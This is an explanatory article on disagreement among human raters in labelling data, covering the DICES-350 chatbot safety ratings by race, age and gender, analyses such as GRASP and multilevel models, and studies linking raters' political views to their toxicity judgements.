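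Estimating a distribution also takes more raters than a vote usually has. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) says that datasets rarely capture disagreement because either too few people rate each item or the developer combines their ratings by a method that enforces consensus. If the true figure is 42.5%, an estimate from five raters will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and one from 15 raters by about 13. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the spread of answers settled at around 15 raters per sentence, though they expect the number to differ in other domains. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 for yes-or-no questions but acknowledge that the cost may be impractical for large datasets. Plank suggests that developers who can't publish each rater's labels for a whole dataset publish them for a small part of it.

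Keeping each rater's label, with a code that links it to the rater's other labels, preserves more information. The developer can compute the distribution or the majority from these labels and can see which raters dissent repeatedly. The developer may even be able to identify groups of raters from the ratings alone. Basile and colleagues describe an experiment on hate speech in which researchers sorted raters by how similarly they had voted, and the clusters gave clues to the raters' backgrounds. The labels still don't show the reason for each vote. One rater may have objected to an insult and another to swearing, so Plank recommends also collecting explanations and notes of uncertainty.

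Information about raters' backgrounds makes their individual labels more useful but puts their privacy at risk. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that records that are detailed enough could let others identify the raters. Many developers don't publish this information. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of the hate speech datasets they examined didn't report who the raters were.

A developer can also store one label per group. Group A's would be "not toxic" and group B's "toxic", which makes the difference obvious. But each label is a majority vote within the group, so it hides that group's minority just as a vote across the whole pool does. The labels leave out the 20% of B who don't find the comment toxic and the 30% of A who do. Because A is so much larger, those 30% are more than half of all the people who call the comment toxic, yet someone who saw only the group labels could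 easily think that only group B holds this opinion. *When the Majority is Wrong* cautions against treating a group as a monolith, and notes that coarse categories can hide the experience of people who belong to several groups. Small groups are also hard to measure, since with five random raters per comment, 24% of comments would have no rater from B.

### One decision from many labels

The full set of labels is useful even though a website must either show a comment or hide it. Basile and colleagues argue that several labels help even when the system must output only one, because single judgments are often unreliable. Different products can also make different decisions from the same data. A children's forum might hide any comment that at least 30% of raters call toxic, while a news site hides only those that at least half call toxic. Another site might send everything between 30% and 70%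 to a moderator. All three could use the distribution in the example, which they could not recover from the label "not toxic".

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a case where an early decision destroyed information. A widely used dataset classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which is a sensible precaution for people deciding what to eat. But they didn't preserve which mushrooms these were, so later researchers can't distinguish them from mushrooms known to be poisonous. The makers could have kept a third class for unknown edibility and still advised people not to eat the mushrooms in it.

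However, keeping the labels doesn't settle which decision is right. Someone still has to choose the cutoff or, as developers do in jury learning, whose predicted votes count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats these as separate problems: perspectivist data shows how people's judgments differ, and a developer must then decide how a model should behave given those differences. Even Wang and colleagues accept a single gold label where the developer has already written a policy for raters to apply.

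### Keeping the careless labels too

The more serious objection is that a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the mistaken ones. Xu and Jurgens concede that observed disagreement may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. Plank lists telling these apart as an unsolved problem, as do Basile and colleagues.

Perspectivists don't have to trust every rater equally, though. Aroyo and Welty measure how far each rater's answers depart from the crowd's on each sentence, and how often the rater agrees with each other individual. They classify a rater as low-quality only if the rater consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with anyone else. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalised for receiving a confusing batch. They report that these measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality raters.

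This test would spare the strict raters whom the Dawid-Skene method treats as error-prone, provided the pool contains enough of them to agree with one another. A single member of a very small group could still look careless. A lazy rater who marks everything "not toxic" could also pass, because the crowd would give most comments the same label. The 90% figure comes from medical sentences, where careless answers may be easier to recognise than in judgments of abuse. Methods for removing bad ratings can improve, however, and a developer could later use a better one to correct mistakes that swung a close vote, but only if it has kept the individual labels.

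The way developers pay raters can also suppress disagreement before any labels are recorded. Munir and colleagues report that crowdworkers often guess what the customer wants instead of giving their own view, because departing from the instructions can cost them their pay or bring penalties across the platform. If a developer keeps every label but rejects the work of raters who depart from the majority, the data will record those guesses rather than the raters' own views.

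## Race, age and gender in ratings of chatbot safety

Pooling ratings hides a group's view only if the group rates differently from others, and most datasets have too few raters per item to show whether it does. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of chatbot safety collected to make such comparisons possible. One part of the data, DICES-350, uses only raters who live in the United States, and several later studies have reanalysed it.

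### 350 conversations and 104 raters

The conversations come from a larger collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. None is longer than five turns. In-house safety experts labelled half of them safe and half unsafe. About 22% touch on race, 14% on politics and 10% on gender. On a separate severity scale, over 40% of the conversations count as benign, most of them banter, and the rest divide about evenly into debatable, moderate and extreme.

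Aroyo and colleagues wanted about ten raters in each of 12 groups, which they formed by crossing three age bands with four racial categories. They recruited 123 people and then removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, a reanalysis of these ratings, counted them by race and gender:

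| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Black | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Multiracial | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| White | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| All | 57 | 47 | 104 |

Aroyo and colleagues removed 14 of the 61 men, 5 of the 62 women, and none of the Latine raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one of the reasons for flagging someone, although each flagged rater's answers were then checked by hand. If a few of the 19 removed raters were careful people with uncommon views, the remaining pool looks more uniform than it should, especially among men.

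Each of the 104 raters in DICES-350 rated all 350 conversations, which gives 36,400 overall ratings. Because everyone rated the same conversations, a difference between groups can't arise from one group having received nastier ones. Every conversation also has ratings from 23 Black raters, so it is possible to check whether they agree with one another about it. Five raters drawn at random from the pool would include the two or more Black raters needed for that check only 31% of the time.

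### One "yes" among 16 questions

Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. Eight questions concerned harmful content, four unfair bias, one misinformation, one political affiliation, and two company policy, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand. A rater's overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if all 16 answers were "no".

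This rule is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose that a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions about safe conversations, and that these slips are independent. The chance of at least one slip in a conversation is:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 0.276

If errors were independent, a rater who answers 98% of the questions correctly would still mark about 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Real errors probably cluster, since a tired rater may get several questions wrong in one conversation, and then fewer conversations are mislabeled. But the overall rating is bound to be noisier than the individual answers. The rule also magnifies the effect of sincere strictness, because a rater who objects to any talk of politics will call a conversation unsafe on that question alone. And two raters who both chose "unsafe" may have had entirely different objections.

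Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Some raters may have judged the whole exchange instead of the chatbot's final reply, as *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found. A harmless answer to a racist remark could then be rated unsafe. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since Aroyo and colleagues describe them as asking what "the conversation" contains.

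### Two measures, opposite rankings

In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Homan and colleagues found that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters chose "unsafe". They suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference, which seems very plausible here. However, they picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the other 349 conversations.

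Across all the conversations, the answer to "which group agrees most with itself?" depends on the measure. Prabhakaran and colleagues used several, including Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, and the average share of a group that chose its most popular answer:

| | Krippendorff's alpha | Share choosing the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.145 | 67.5% |
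| Black | 0.193 | 70.5% |
| Latine | 0.215 | 71.6% |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 66.1% |
| White | 0.145 | 74.4% |

White raters rank first for agreement on the simple share and joint last on alpha. They chose "safe" more often than the other groups did, and people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for this, but the simple share doesn't. The simple share shows a developer who takes a majority vote how lopsided the votes will be. Alpha is the better guide to whether members of a group pick out the same conversations as unsafe, and on that measure every racial group agrees only weakly.

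### Why the experts found more conversations unsafe

The experts who labelled the conversations also write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One of them labelled each conversation, and a group of five verified the label. Their labels differ from the majority vote of the 104 raters on 34% of the conversations, almost always in the same direction:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
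|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd voted "safe" on three fifths of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe. Majority voting explains part of this difference. A third of the individual ratings were "unsafe", but only 24% of the conversations had an unsafe majority, so a lower cutoff would have brought the crowd closer to the experts on some conversations. The raters' habit of judging the whole exchange, including the user's words, is a less likely cause. The user was usually the provocative one, so this habit should have produced more "unsafe" ratings, not fewer.

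Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the reasons experts and crowd raters gave for calling chatbot conversations unsafe. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, for 24.6% of conversations, and the crowd for 11.6%. Experts cited bias about gender or sexuality for 11.5%, and the crowd for 2.8%. The crowd more often objected to harmful advice and to replies in which the chatbot tolerated abuse directed at it. When a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", the chatbot said it might not be the best one to ask and asked the reason for the question. The experts called that unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe.

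Other disagreements arose because the experts knew company policy. In one conversation, a user talked about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the chatbot joined in. The experts marked it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the law on them varies by state. Experts and crowd cited policy violations at about the same rate, but often in different conversations. The correlation between their answers was 0.39 for policy, compared with 0.66 for harmful content and 0.70 for political affiliation. Wang, Díaz and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a difference in expertise, since the experts know the institution's rules and the crowd knows how ordinary people react to a remark.

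That description fits the fireworks case. If the label is meant to record policy, the experts are right almost by definition, and better instructions could have led the crowd to agree with them. The bias cases are harder. Agreement between crowd and experts was only 0.08 on conversations about gender and sexism, compared with 0.28 on health, on a scale where 0 means chance. The share of raters who said "unsafe" varied little across the gender and sexism conversations, which Wang, Díaz and colleagues take as a sign that neither unclear conversations nor random error caused the gap. But raters who answered at random would also produce similar shares for each conversation. The difference in reasons is better evidence that many raters have a higher threshold for calling something biased.

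The gap between raters and experts appears in every demographic group. Agreement with the experts was 0.16 for White raters and 0.20 to 0.22 for the other racial groups; 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women; and 0.18 to 0.23 for the three age groups. White raters' correlation with the experts was also only slightly lower, and the confidence intervals mostly overlapped. Nobody has published the experts' own backgrounds, so their effect on the gap is unknown. Only 24% of the raters were White, far below the national share. Since White raters leaned towards "safe", a pool that matched the national population would probably have disagreed with the experts even more.

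### GRASP: comparing real groups with shuffled ones

Prabhakaran and colleagues designed GRASP to find out which groups hold a view of their own. For each group, they measure how well its members agree with one another (by Krippendorff's alpha) and how well they agree with everyone outside the group (by a version of alpha that pairs insiders with outsiders). They then divide the first figure by the second. For White men:

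0.218 / 0.173 = 1.26

A ratio of 1 means that members of a group agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. They agree more with one another if the ratio is above 1 and more with outsiders if it is below 1, in which case group membership is a poor indicator of a shared view.

Small groups can produce high or low ratios by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues ran permutation tests. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the 104 raters, left the ratings unchanged, and recalculated the ratio for the raters now labeled "White men". They repeated this many times and counted how often the random group's ratio was at least as extreme as the real group's. The method suits these data because it keeps each person's 350 ratings together, whereas many standard tests would treat them as independent.

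Neither age nor gender passed on its own. The ratios were 0.97 for Generation Z, 1.05 for millennials and 0.98 for older raters, and 1.07 for men and 0.92 for women, all of which could easily arise from shuffling. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters stood out, with 1.14. More groups passed once Prabhakaran and colleagues crossed race with gender:

| | Raters | Agreement inside the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
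|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The table shows that White men agreed with one another fairly well and White women hardly at all, which explains the low alpha for White raters as a whole. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the men's agreement to a strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The nine Asian women agreed with raters outside their group almost twice as well as with one another. A developer who stored one label for Asian women would be recording the majority view of nine people who agreed little on this question.

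These results are suggestive, but most are weak. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups, and six had ratios that passed the significance test. Their test counts only the extreme end nearest to the observed value, so about one group in ten, or two of the 20, would pass by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the ratio for White men remained significant. Several other measures for White men also remained significant, so the finding doesn't depend on one formula, but it rests on nine men, and a different nine could have given a different result. They present the analysis as exploratory and recommend it mainly as a way of deciding whom to recruit.

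### Multilevel models and intersectional effects

A group can also be stricter than others on average, which GRASP doesn't measure directly. Homan and colleagues studied this with Bayesian multilevel models. The 8,050 ratings from Black raters in DICES-350 came from only 23 people. If two of them are very strict, 700 ratings lean towards "unsafe", and in an ordinary regression this could look like an effect of race.

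A multilevel model deals with this by giving every rater and every conversation its own adjustment. In simplified form:

leaning towards "unsafe" = overall level + this rater's strictness + this conversation's harmfulness + effects of the rater's race, gender, age and education

A low total predicts "safe", a medium one "unsure" and a high one "unsafe". The model estimates all the parts together, including how much individuals vary within a group. If they vary a lot, the estimate for the group stays uncertain even when each person has judged many conversations. The model is Bayesian, so it starts from loose assumptions about each effect and updates them with the data. It produces a range of values for each effect, and a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

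Unfortunately, Homan and colleagues didn't analyse DICES-350 alone. They combined it with ratings of 990 other conversations by raters from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters, and their models include no term for country. They found a large effect for South Asian raters, but many of these raters probably lived in India, so it can't count as evidence about disagreement within one country. The other estimates are more relevant, though still not purely American. In the table, a ratio above 1 means leaning towards "unsafe", and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference:

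| | Ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with White | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| Latine compared with White | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| East Asian compared with White | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Indigenous compared with White | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Trend with increasing age | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

Homan and colleagues call these figures odds ratios, but their model uses a probit scale, so the figures are only roughly equivalent to odds ratios. Their directions and intervals are therefore more reliable than their exact sizes. The data are consistent with zero difference for Black raters, Latine raters and women. A rater who is one standard deviation stricter than others of the same background has a ratio of about 2.5, which is larger than any group difference in the table.

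The intersectional model lets the effect of gender differ by race. Among White raters, women leaned slightly towards "unsafe" compared with men, with a ratio of 1.27 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.88. For East Asian women, the model multiplies this by a further 0.465, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.93:

1.27 × 0.465 = 0.59

So East Asian women leaned towards "safe" compared with East Asian men, while White women, if anything, leaned the other way compared with White men. A model with a single gender effect would average these two differences and show neither. For Black and Latine women, the extra multipliers were 0.75 and 0.97, with wide intervals that included 1. The finding for East Asian women is probably only weak support for the odd result that GRASP gave for Asian women, because both analyses rest on much the same few women. The combined pool had only 24 East Asian raters, and DICES-350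 had 21 Asian raters.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on age. Homan and colleagues estimated that older raters were clearly less likely to say "unsafe" (one sentence of their results says the opposite, but the coefficient, the figure and the discussion agree), whereas age made no difference in GRASP. Both findings can be true, because young raters could be stricter on average without agreeing any better about which conversations are unsafe. The age effect may also come partly from the ratings outside DICES-350. It doesn't hold for every conversation, since 67% of the oldest group called the lynching exchange unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

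Homan and colleagues also found that Black and Latine raters moved further towards "unsafe" than White raters did between the first round of ratings and DICES-350, by ratios of 1.68 (interval 1.30 to 2.18) and 1.44 (1.09 to 1.90). DICES-350 contains more conversations that experts considered unsafe, so the researchers guessed that raters of colour are more sensitive to serious harm. They tested this using the experts' ratings of severity and found no support for it among Black raters, whom severity affected almost identically to White raters (0.99, interval 0.87 to 1.12). The result for Latine raters was inconclusive. Since the rounds mostly used different people, the earlier pattern may reflect who took part.

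The guess held only for Indigenous raters, whose estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% on benign conversations to 53% on extreme ones, compared with a difference of 11 percentage points for White raters. The study had only ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues call it "staggering" that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.7, so they could be somewhat less likely or many times more likely to do so. Homan and colleagues also report that the intersectional models, which include crossed effects, had roughly the same predictive power as the plain ones. This makes them much more useful for describing which groups differ than for predicting a new rater's answer.

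### Language models tested against each group

More recent work uses DICES-350 to check whether language models can replace human raters without favouring one group's view. In an early test of GPT-4 on DICES data, Movva and colleagues found no clear alignment with any gender or race, according to a review of such studies in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024). The same review reports that studies of single datasets have reached contradictory conclusions, even on closely related tasks.

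*AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model's ratings preserve the judgments that a pool of human raters shares. Four models passed when the humans came from the whole pool: two from Google (Gemma-3-12B and Gemini-3.1-Pro) and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When the test was repeated separately in 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latine raters, a problem that testing against the whole pool did not reveal. With 13 groups, a single failure could be chance. Three models failing in the same group is harder to dismiss, even though all three were compared with the same 22 people and two of the models are closely related. Latine raters also had the highest alpha of any racial group, and a model that rates differently may be easier to detect among people who agree with one another.

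### Provoked conversations and missing politics

People wrote these conversations to make a chatbot misbehave, and Aroyo and colleagues balanced the sample between safe and unsafe ones. Ordinary users produce far fewer borderline exchanges, so raters would probably agree more often about everyday chats. But borderline cases are where a label makes a difference to a developer. Aroyo and colleagues also warn that 350 conversations is a small sample, and that a larger one might reveal patterns that depend on the topic. About 22% of the conversations touch on race, which leaves fewer than 80 in which to look for racial differences like those the lynching exchange suggests.

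The broad categories also limit the findings. "Asian" covers people with roots in very different places, and the oldest age group has no upper limit. Splitting the categories further would leave very few people in each. Even with the broad categories, the sample included only seven Black men and four multiracial women, and Prabhakaran and colleagues considered some combinations of race and age too small to test.

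The dataset also doesn't include the raters' political views, although it includes their education and sexual orientation. In the United States, political views are related to race, age and gender, so some of the differences in these tables could be political. Raters of the same race, age and gender may also disagree along political lines, which can't be detected in these data.

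## Political views and beliefs in ratings of toxicity

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked raters in the United States about their beliefs and about their politics, which DICES didn't record. They compared the raters' answers with their judgments of three kinds of post: racist remarks about Black people, swearing, and posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them.

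### 641 raters and 15 posts

In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five from each of three categories. About 59% of the raters were liberal and 29% conservative; 85% were White and 13% Black. The anti-Black posts included "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". One of the posts with swearing was a complaint about mosquito bites. Each post belonged to only one category, so swearing couldn't affect the ratings of the anti-Black posts.

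Raters said how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the first two answers into an offensiveness score. The raters then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. One was the Modern Racism Scale, from 1986, which Sap and colleagues use to measure "racist beliefs". One of its questions is whether discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

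For the anti-Black posts, the correlations were:

| | With offensiveness ratings | With racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for the freedom to say offensive things | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservatism | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Race made less difference: on the five-point scale, Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 and White raters 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly on how racist the posts were. The direction of the difference may also depend on the posts. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters who were not Black gave content targeting Black people higher toxicity ratings than Black raters did. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a reanalysis of several toxicity datasets, found a link between raters' ethnicity and polarised ratings in all of them except Sap and colleagues'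 data.

### What a correlation of −0.37 means

The correlation between conservatism and offensiveness ratings is −0.37, so conservatism accounts for about 14% (0.37 squared) of the variance in raters' average scores. The other 86% is variation among raters with the same politics. A rater one standard deviation more conservative than another would score the anti-Black posts about a third of a point lower.

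These figures describe each rater's average over five posts, whereas a dataset is made of single ratings. Averaging cancels some of a rater's reactions to particular posts, such as a dislike of one joke, and makes the steady tendency easier to see. Suppose that a rater's scores for any two anti-Black posts correlate at 0.3. The correlation between politics and a single rating would then be:

−0.37 × √((1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5) = −0.25

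Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between a rater's scores on different posts, politics would account for about 6% of the variance in single ratings of a post. Whatever the correlation, this share will be lower than 14% unless each rater reacts to all five posts in exactly the same way.

Politics may also matter mainly because it goes along with beliefs about race. In this sample, conservatism and racist beliefs correlated at 0.70. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates what remains of the link between politics and offensiveness among raters with equal scores for racist beliefs:

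(−0.374 + 0.513 × 0.703) / √((1 − 0.513²) × (1 − 0.703²)) = −0.02

Among raters with equal scores on the scale of racist beliefs, almost no association remains between politics and toxicity ratings. The same calculation for racist beliefs, among raters with equal politics, gives −0.38. A conservative who scored low on the scale would probably have rated these posts much as a liberal with the same score did.

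However, the scale and the posts overlap in content. The scale includes a question about whether the government shows minorities more respect than they deserve, and one of the posts reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white". People who agree with a post are unlikely to find it offensive, so part of the correlation may reflect agreement with the posts. Recruitment may also have strengthened the correlation, because some invitations emphasised free speech and others hate speech, which could have attracted people with firm opinions on either. Still, careless clicking would not produce correlations this large, so most of the relationship must be systematic disagreement. This does not settle whether a developer should give weight to judgments that follow from racist beliefs.

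### A more ordinary labelling task

The second study was closer to the way developers collect labels. Sap and colleagues had 173 people give 3,171 ratings to 571 posts. They aimed for six raters per post: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters. To save time, they asked only one question about each attitude.

The relationships were weaker. For anti-Black posts, racist beliefs had a coefficient of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. Belief that hate speech does harm had a coefficient of 0.12 for offensiveness, which just missed significance, and 0.15 for racism. Neither politics nor race had a significant effect on either rating. These coefficients come from a model that gives each rater a separate adjustment, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier correlations. But one would expect weaker results from single ratings and one-question measures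 of belief.

A non-significant result from 173 people doesn't rule out an effect of politics, and it suggests that a developer with an ordinary dataset could easily miss one.

### African American English and swearing

For posts in African American English, the direction reversed, and conservative raters gave higher ratings than liberal ones. In the second study, conservatism had a coefficient of 0.14 for offensiveness and 0.21 for racism. The coefficient rose to 0.47 for racism ratings of posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters connect the dialect with Black speakers and consider any reference to race racist.

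The first study gives the reversal only weak support. Racist beliefs correlated with racism ratings at 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variance, and nothing correlated significantly with offensiveness. Black and White raters did not differ significantly in either study. One exploratory result suggests the opposite of the reversal, because liberal raters, but not conservative ones, rated the posts in African American English as significantly more racist than the posts with swearing. However, there were twice as many liberals, so a difference of the same size could have been significant for them and not for conservatives.

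Conservatives also rated swearing as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.17 in the first study. Traditionalism, which covers obedience, self-restraint and respect for elders, correlated more strongly with these ratings, at 0.25. The same person may therefore be lenient about a remark on Black doctors and strict about a swear word. A statistical model that gives each rater one level of strictness, as Homan and colleagues' did, would average the two. Adding conservatives to a liberal pool would probably make the labels more lenient on racist remarks and stricter on swearing.

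These differences are small compared with the differences between kinds of post. Raters as a whole scored the anti-Black posts at least 2.4 standard deviations higher than the other posts on both offensiveness and racism.

### Whose ratings Perspective matched

Sap and colleagues also tested whether Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, matched some raters better than others. They obtained its scores for the 571 posts in October 2021. They split the raters into high and low scorers on each attitude, and into groups by politics, gender and race, then correlated each group's ratings with Perspective's scores.

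On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English, the scores correlated more strongly with women's racism ratings than with men's, by 0.22. They also correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who believe strongly in "proper" English than with those of people who don't, by 0.14. The correlations for liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly for any kind of post.

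Sap and colleagues conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate anti-Black toxicity as raters with racist beliefs do. The correlations can't establish this, because they show whether Perspective and a group put the posts in a similar order, and would be the same if Perspective's scores were all twice as high. Raters low in racist beliefs may also have given most anti-Black posts high ratings, which would leave little variation for Perspective's scores to match.

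The case study included 80 comparisons, of which 13 were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce about four if the tests were independent, so some of the alignment is probably real. The evidence is better for gender and views on proper English than for racist beliefs. Sap and colleagues describe the case study as a pilot.

### Agreement within and between parties

Members of the same party can disagree with one another even when the parties' average ratings differ. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, collected ratings that can be used to measure agreement within parties. Their raters labelled 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, about half of them selected for mentioning guns or abortion. Because 66% of the raters in a pilot were Democrats and 23% were Republicans,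 the main study reserved at least six of the 20 places on each comment for each of Democrats, Republicans and Independents.

Democrats and Independents agreed best, with a kappa of 0.43, and the other two pairs of groups agreed less. This could be a sign of political division, or people might disagree just as much with members of their own party. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) applied the GRASP measures to these ratings and to 5,000 of the comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected. As before, a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders:

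| | Agreement inside the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments: Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 1.19 |
| News comments: Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.90 |
| News comments: Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 1.17 |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments: Democrats | 0.283 | 0.258 | 1.10 |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments: Republicans | 0.185 | 0.237 | 0.78 |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments: Independents | 0.292 | 0.266 | 1.10 |

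In both datasets, Republicans agreed slightly less with one another than with everyone else, while Democrats and Independents agreed only slightly more among themselves. A rater's party is therefore a poor predictor of which comments that rater will find offensive. When Pandita and colleagues compared the groups' most popular answers on the news comments, agreement with everyone else was higher, at 0.32 to 0.49, because taking the most popular answer cancels out individual reactions, as averaging does.

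A few raters can change these results. Pandita and colleagues removed 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents from Kumar and colleagues' ratings because they agreed very little with anyone else. The Republicans' ratio then rose from 0.78 to 1.12. Removing the 12 Republicans reveals a shared view if they were careless, but exaggerates how much Republicans agree if they were careful raters with unusual opinions.

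### Predicting how political opponents would rate

Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked the raters to predict whether people with other political affiliations would find each comment offensive, a method called vicarious annotation. One comment said that Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and wrongly predicted that Independents would too.

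If one group could predict another's ratings accurately, a developer could hire fewer raters from the second group. Pandita and colleagues measured how well the predictions matched the target group's own ratings. The last column gives the target group's agreement with itself, for comparison:

| | Agreement of the predictions with the target group | Agreement inside the target group |
|---|---|---|
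| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.127 | 0.139 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.145 | 0.208 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.171 | 0.208 |

Independents' predictions of how Democrats and Republicans would rate matched those groups' ratings at least as closely as members of each party matched one another. Pandita and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer with a small budget could hire slightly more Independents. But Independents' own ratings had an agreement of 0.178 with everyone else's, and their predictions did no better on average, so asking them to imagine someone else's reaction seems to have added little. Pandita and colleagues also warn against relying on Independents where people insult a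 marginal group in coded language that most raters would miss.

It is unclear which party understands its opponents least. Weerasooriya and colleagues found that Republicans were the worst predictors, but Pandita and colleagues, who used other measures on the same ratings, found that Democrats were the most isolated. The differences are small, and Pandita and colleagues warn against treating their p-values as ordinary tests of significance.

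### Labels for election posts

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 people in the United States labeled 1,000 posts on X about the 2024 presidential election, with three people labeling each post. They decided whether each post contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire, and could choose any number of these.

Raters' political ideology was most strongly associated with their use of the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27, compared with 0.17 for "hate speech". Cramér's V measures how much the frequency of a label differs between groups, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a perfect association. It doesn't show which group used the label more. Centrists used "speculation" most. Conservatives used it slightly less than liberals did and used "hate speech" more.

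This and the finding that conservatives are more lenient about racist remarks can both be true. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues defined hate speech to include false statements that damage a person's reputation, and election posts contain many attacks on politicians. A conservative could object to those attacks and still not find the remark about Black doctors offensive.

The sample is also too small to show much about conservatives, since only six of the 34 raters called themselves conservative or very conservative, and three were Republicans. The tests treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around 88 of them. If politics made no difference, but raters called 40% of posts speculation on average and individuals typically differed from that by 20 percentage points out of personal habit, dividing the 34 people into five groups at random would give a V of about 0.15.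 The V of 0.27 for speculation is well above that level, but the 0.17 for hate speech is not.

All these studies used American raters, and American parties and racial history may have shaped the results. A similar test would be possible in Indonesia with IndoToxic2024, which Xu and Jurgens list. This collection of Indonesian texts with toxicity labels records each rater's presidential vote, ethnicity and religion.

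### Agreement about which hate speech to remove

The best evidence that the two parties agree comes from *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024). In December 2023, they surveyed 3,357 people, with quotas to match the national population. Each person read four profiles of a social media user's posts and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account. The profiles varied at random in four ways: the group under attack (Black people, Jews, Palestinians or White people), the user's party, the user's position in society, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement. Because these features varied independently, they could estimate how each one affected the decisions.

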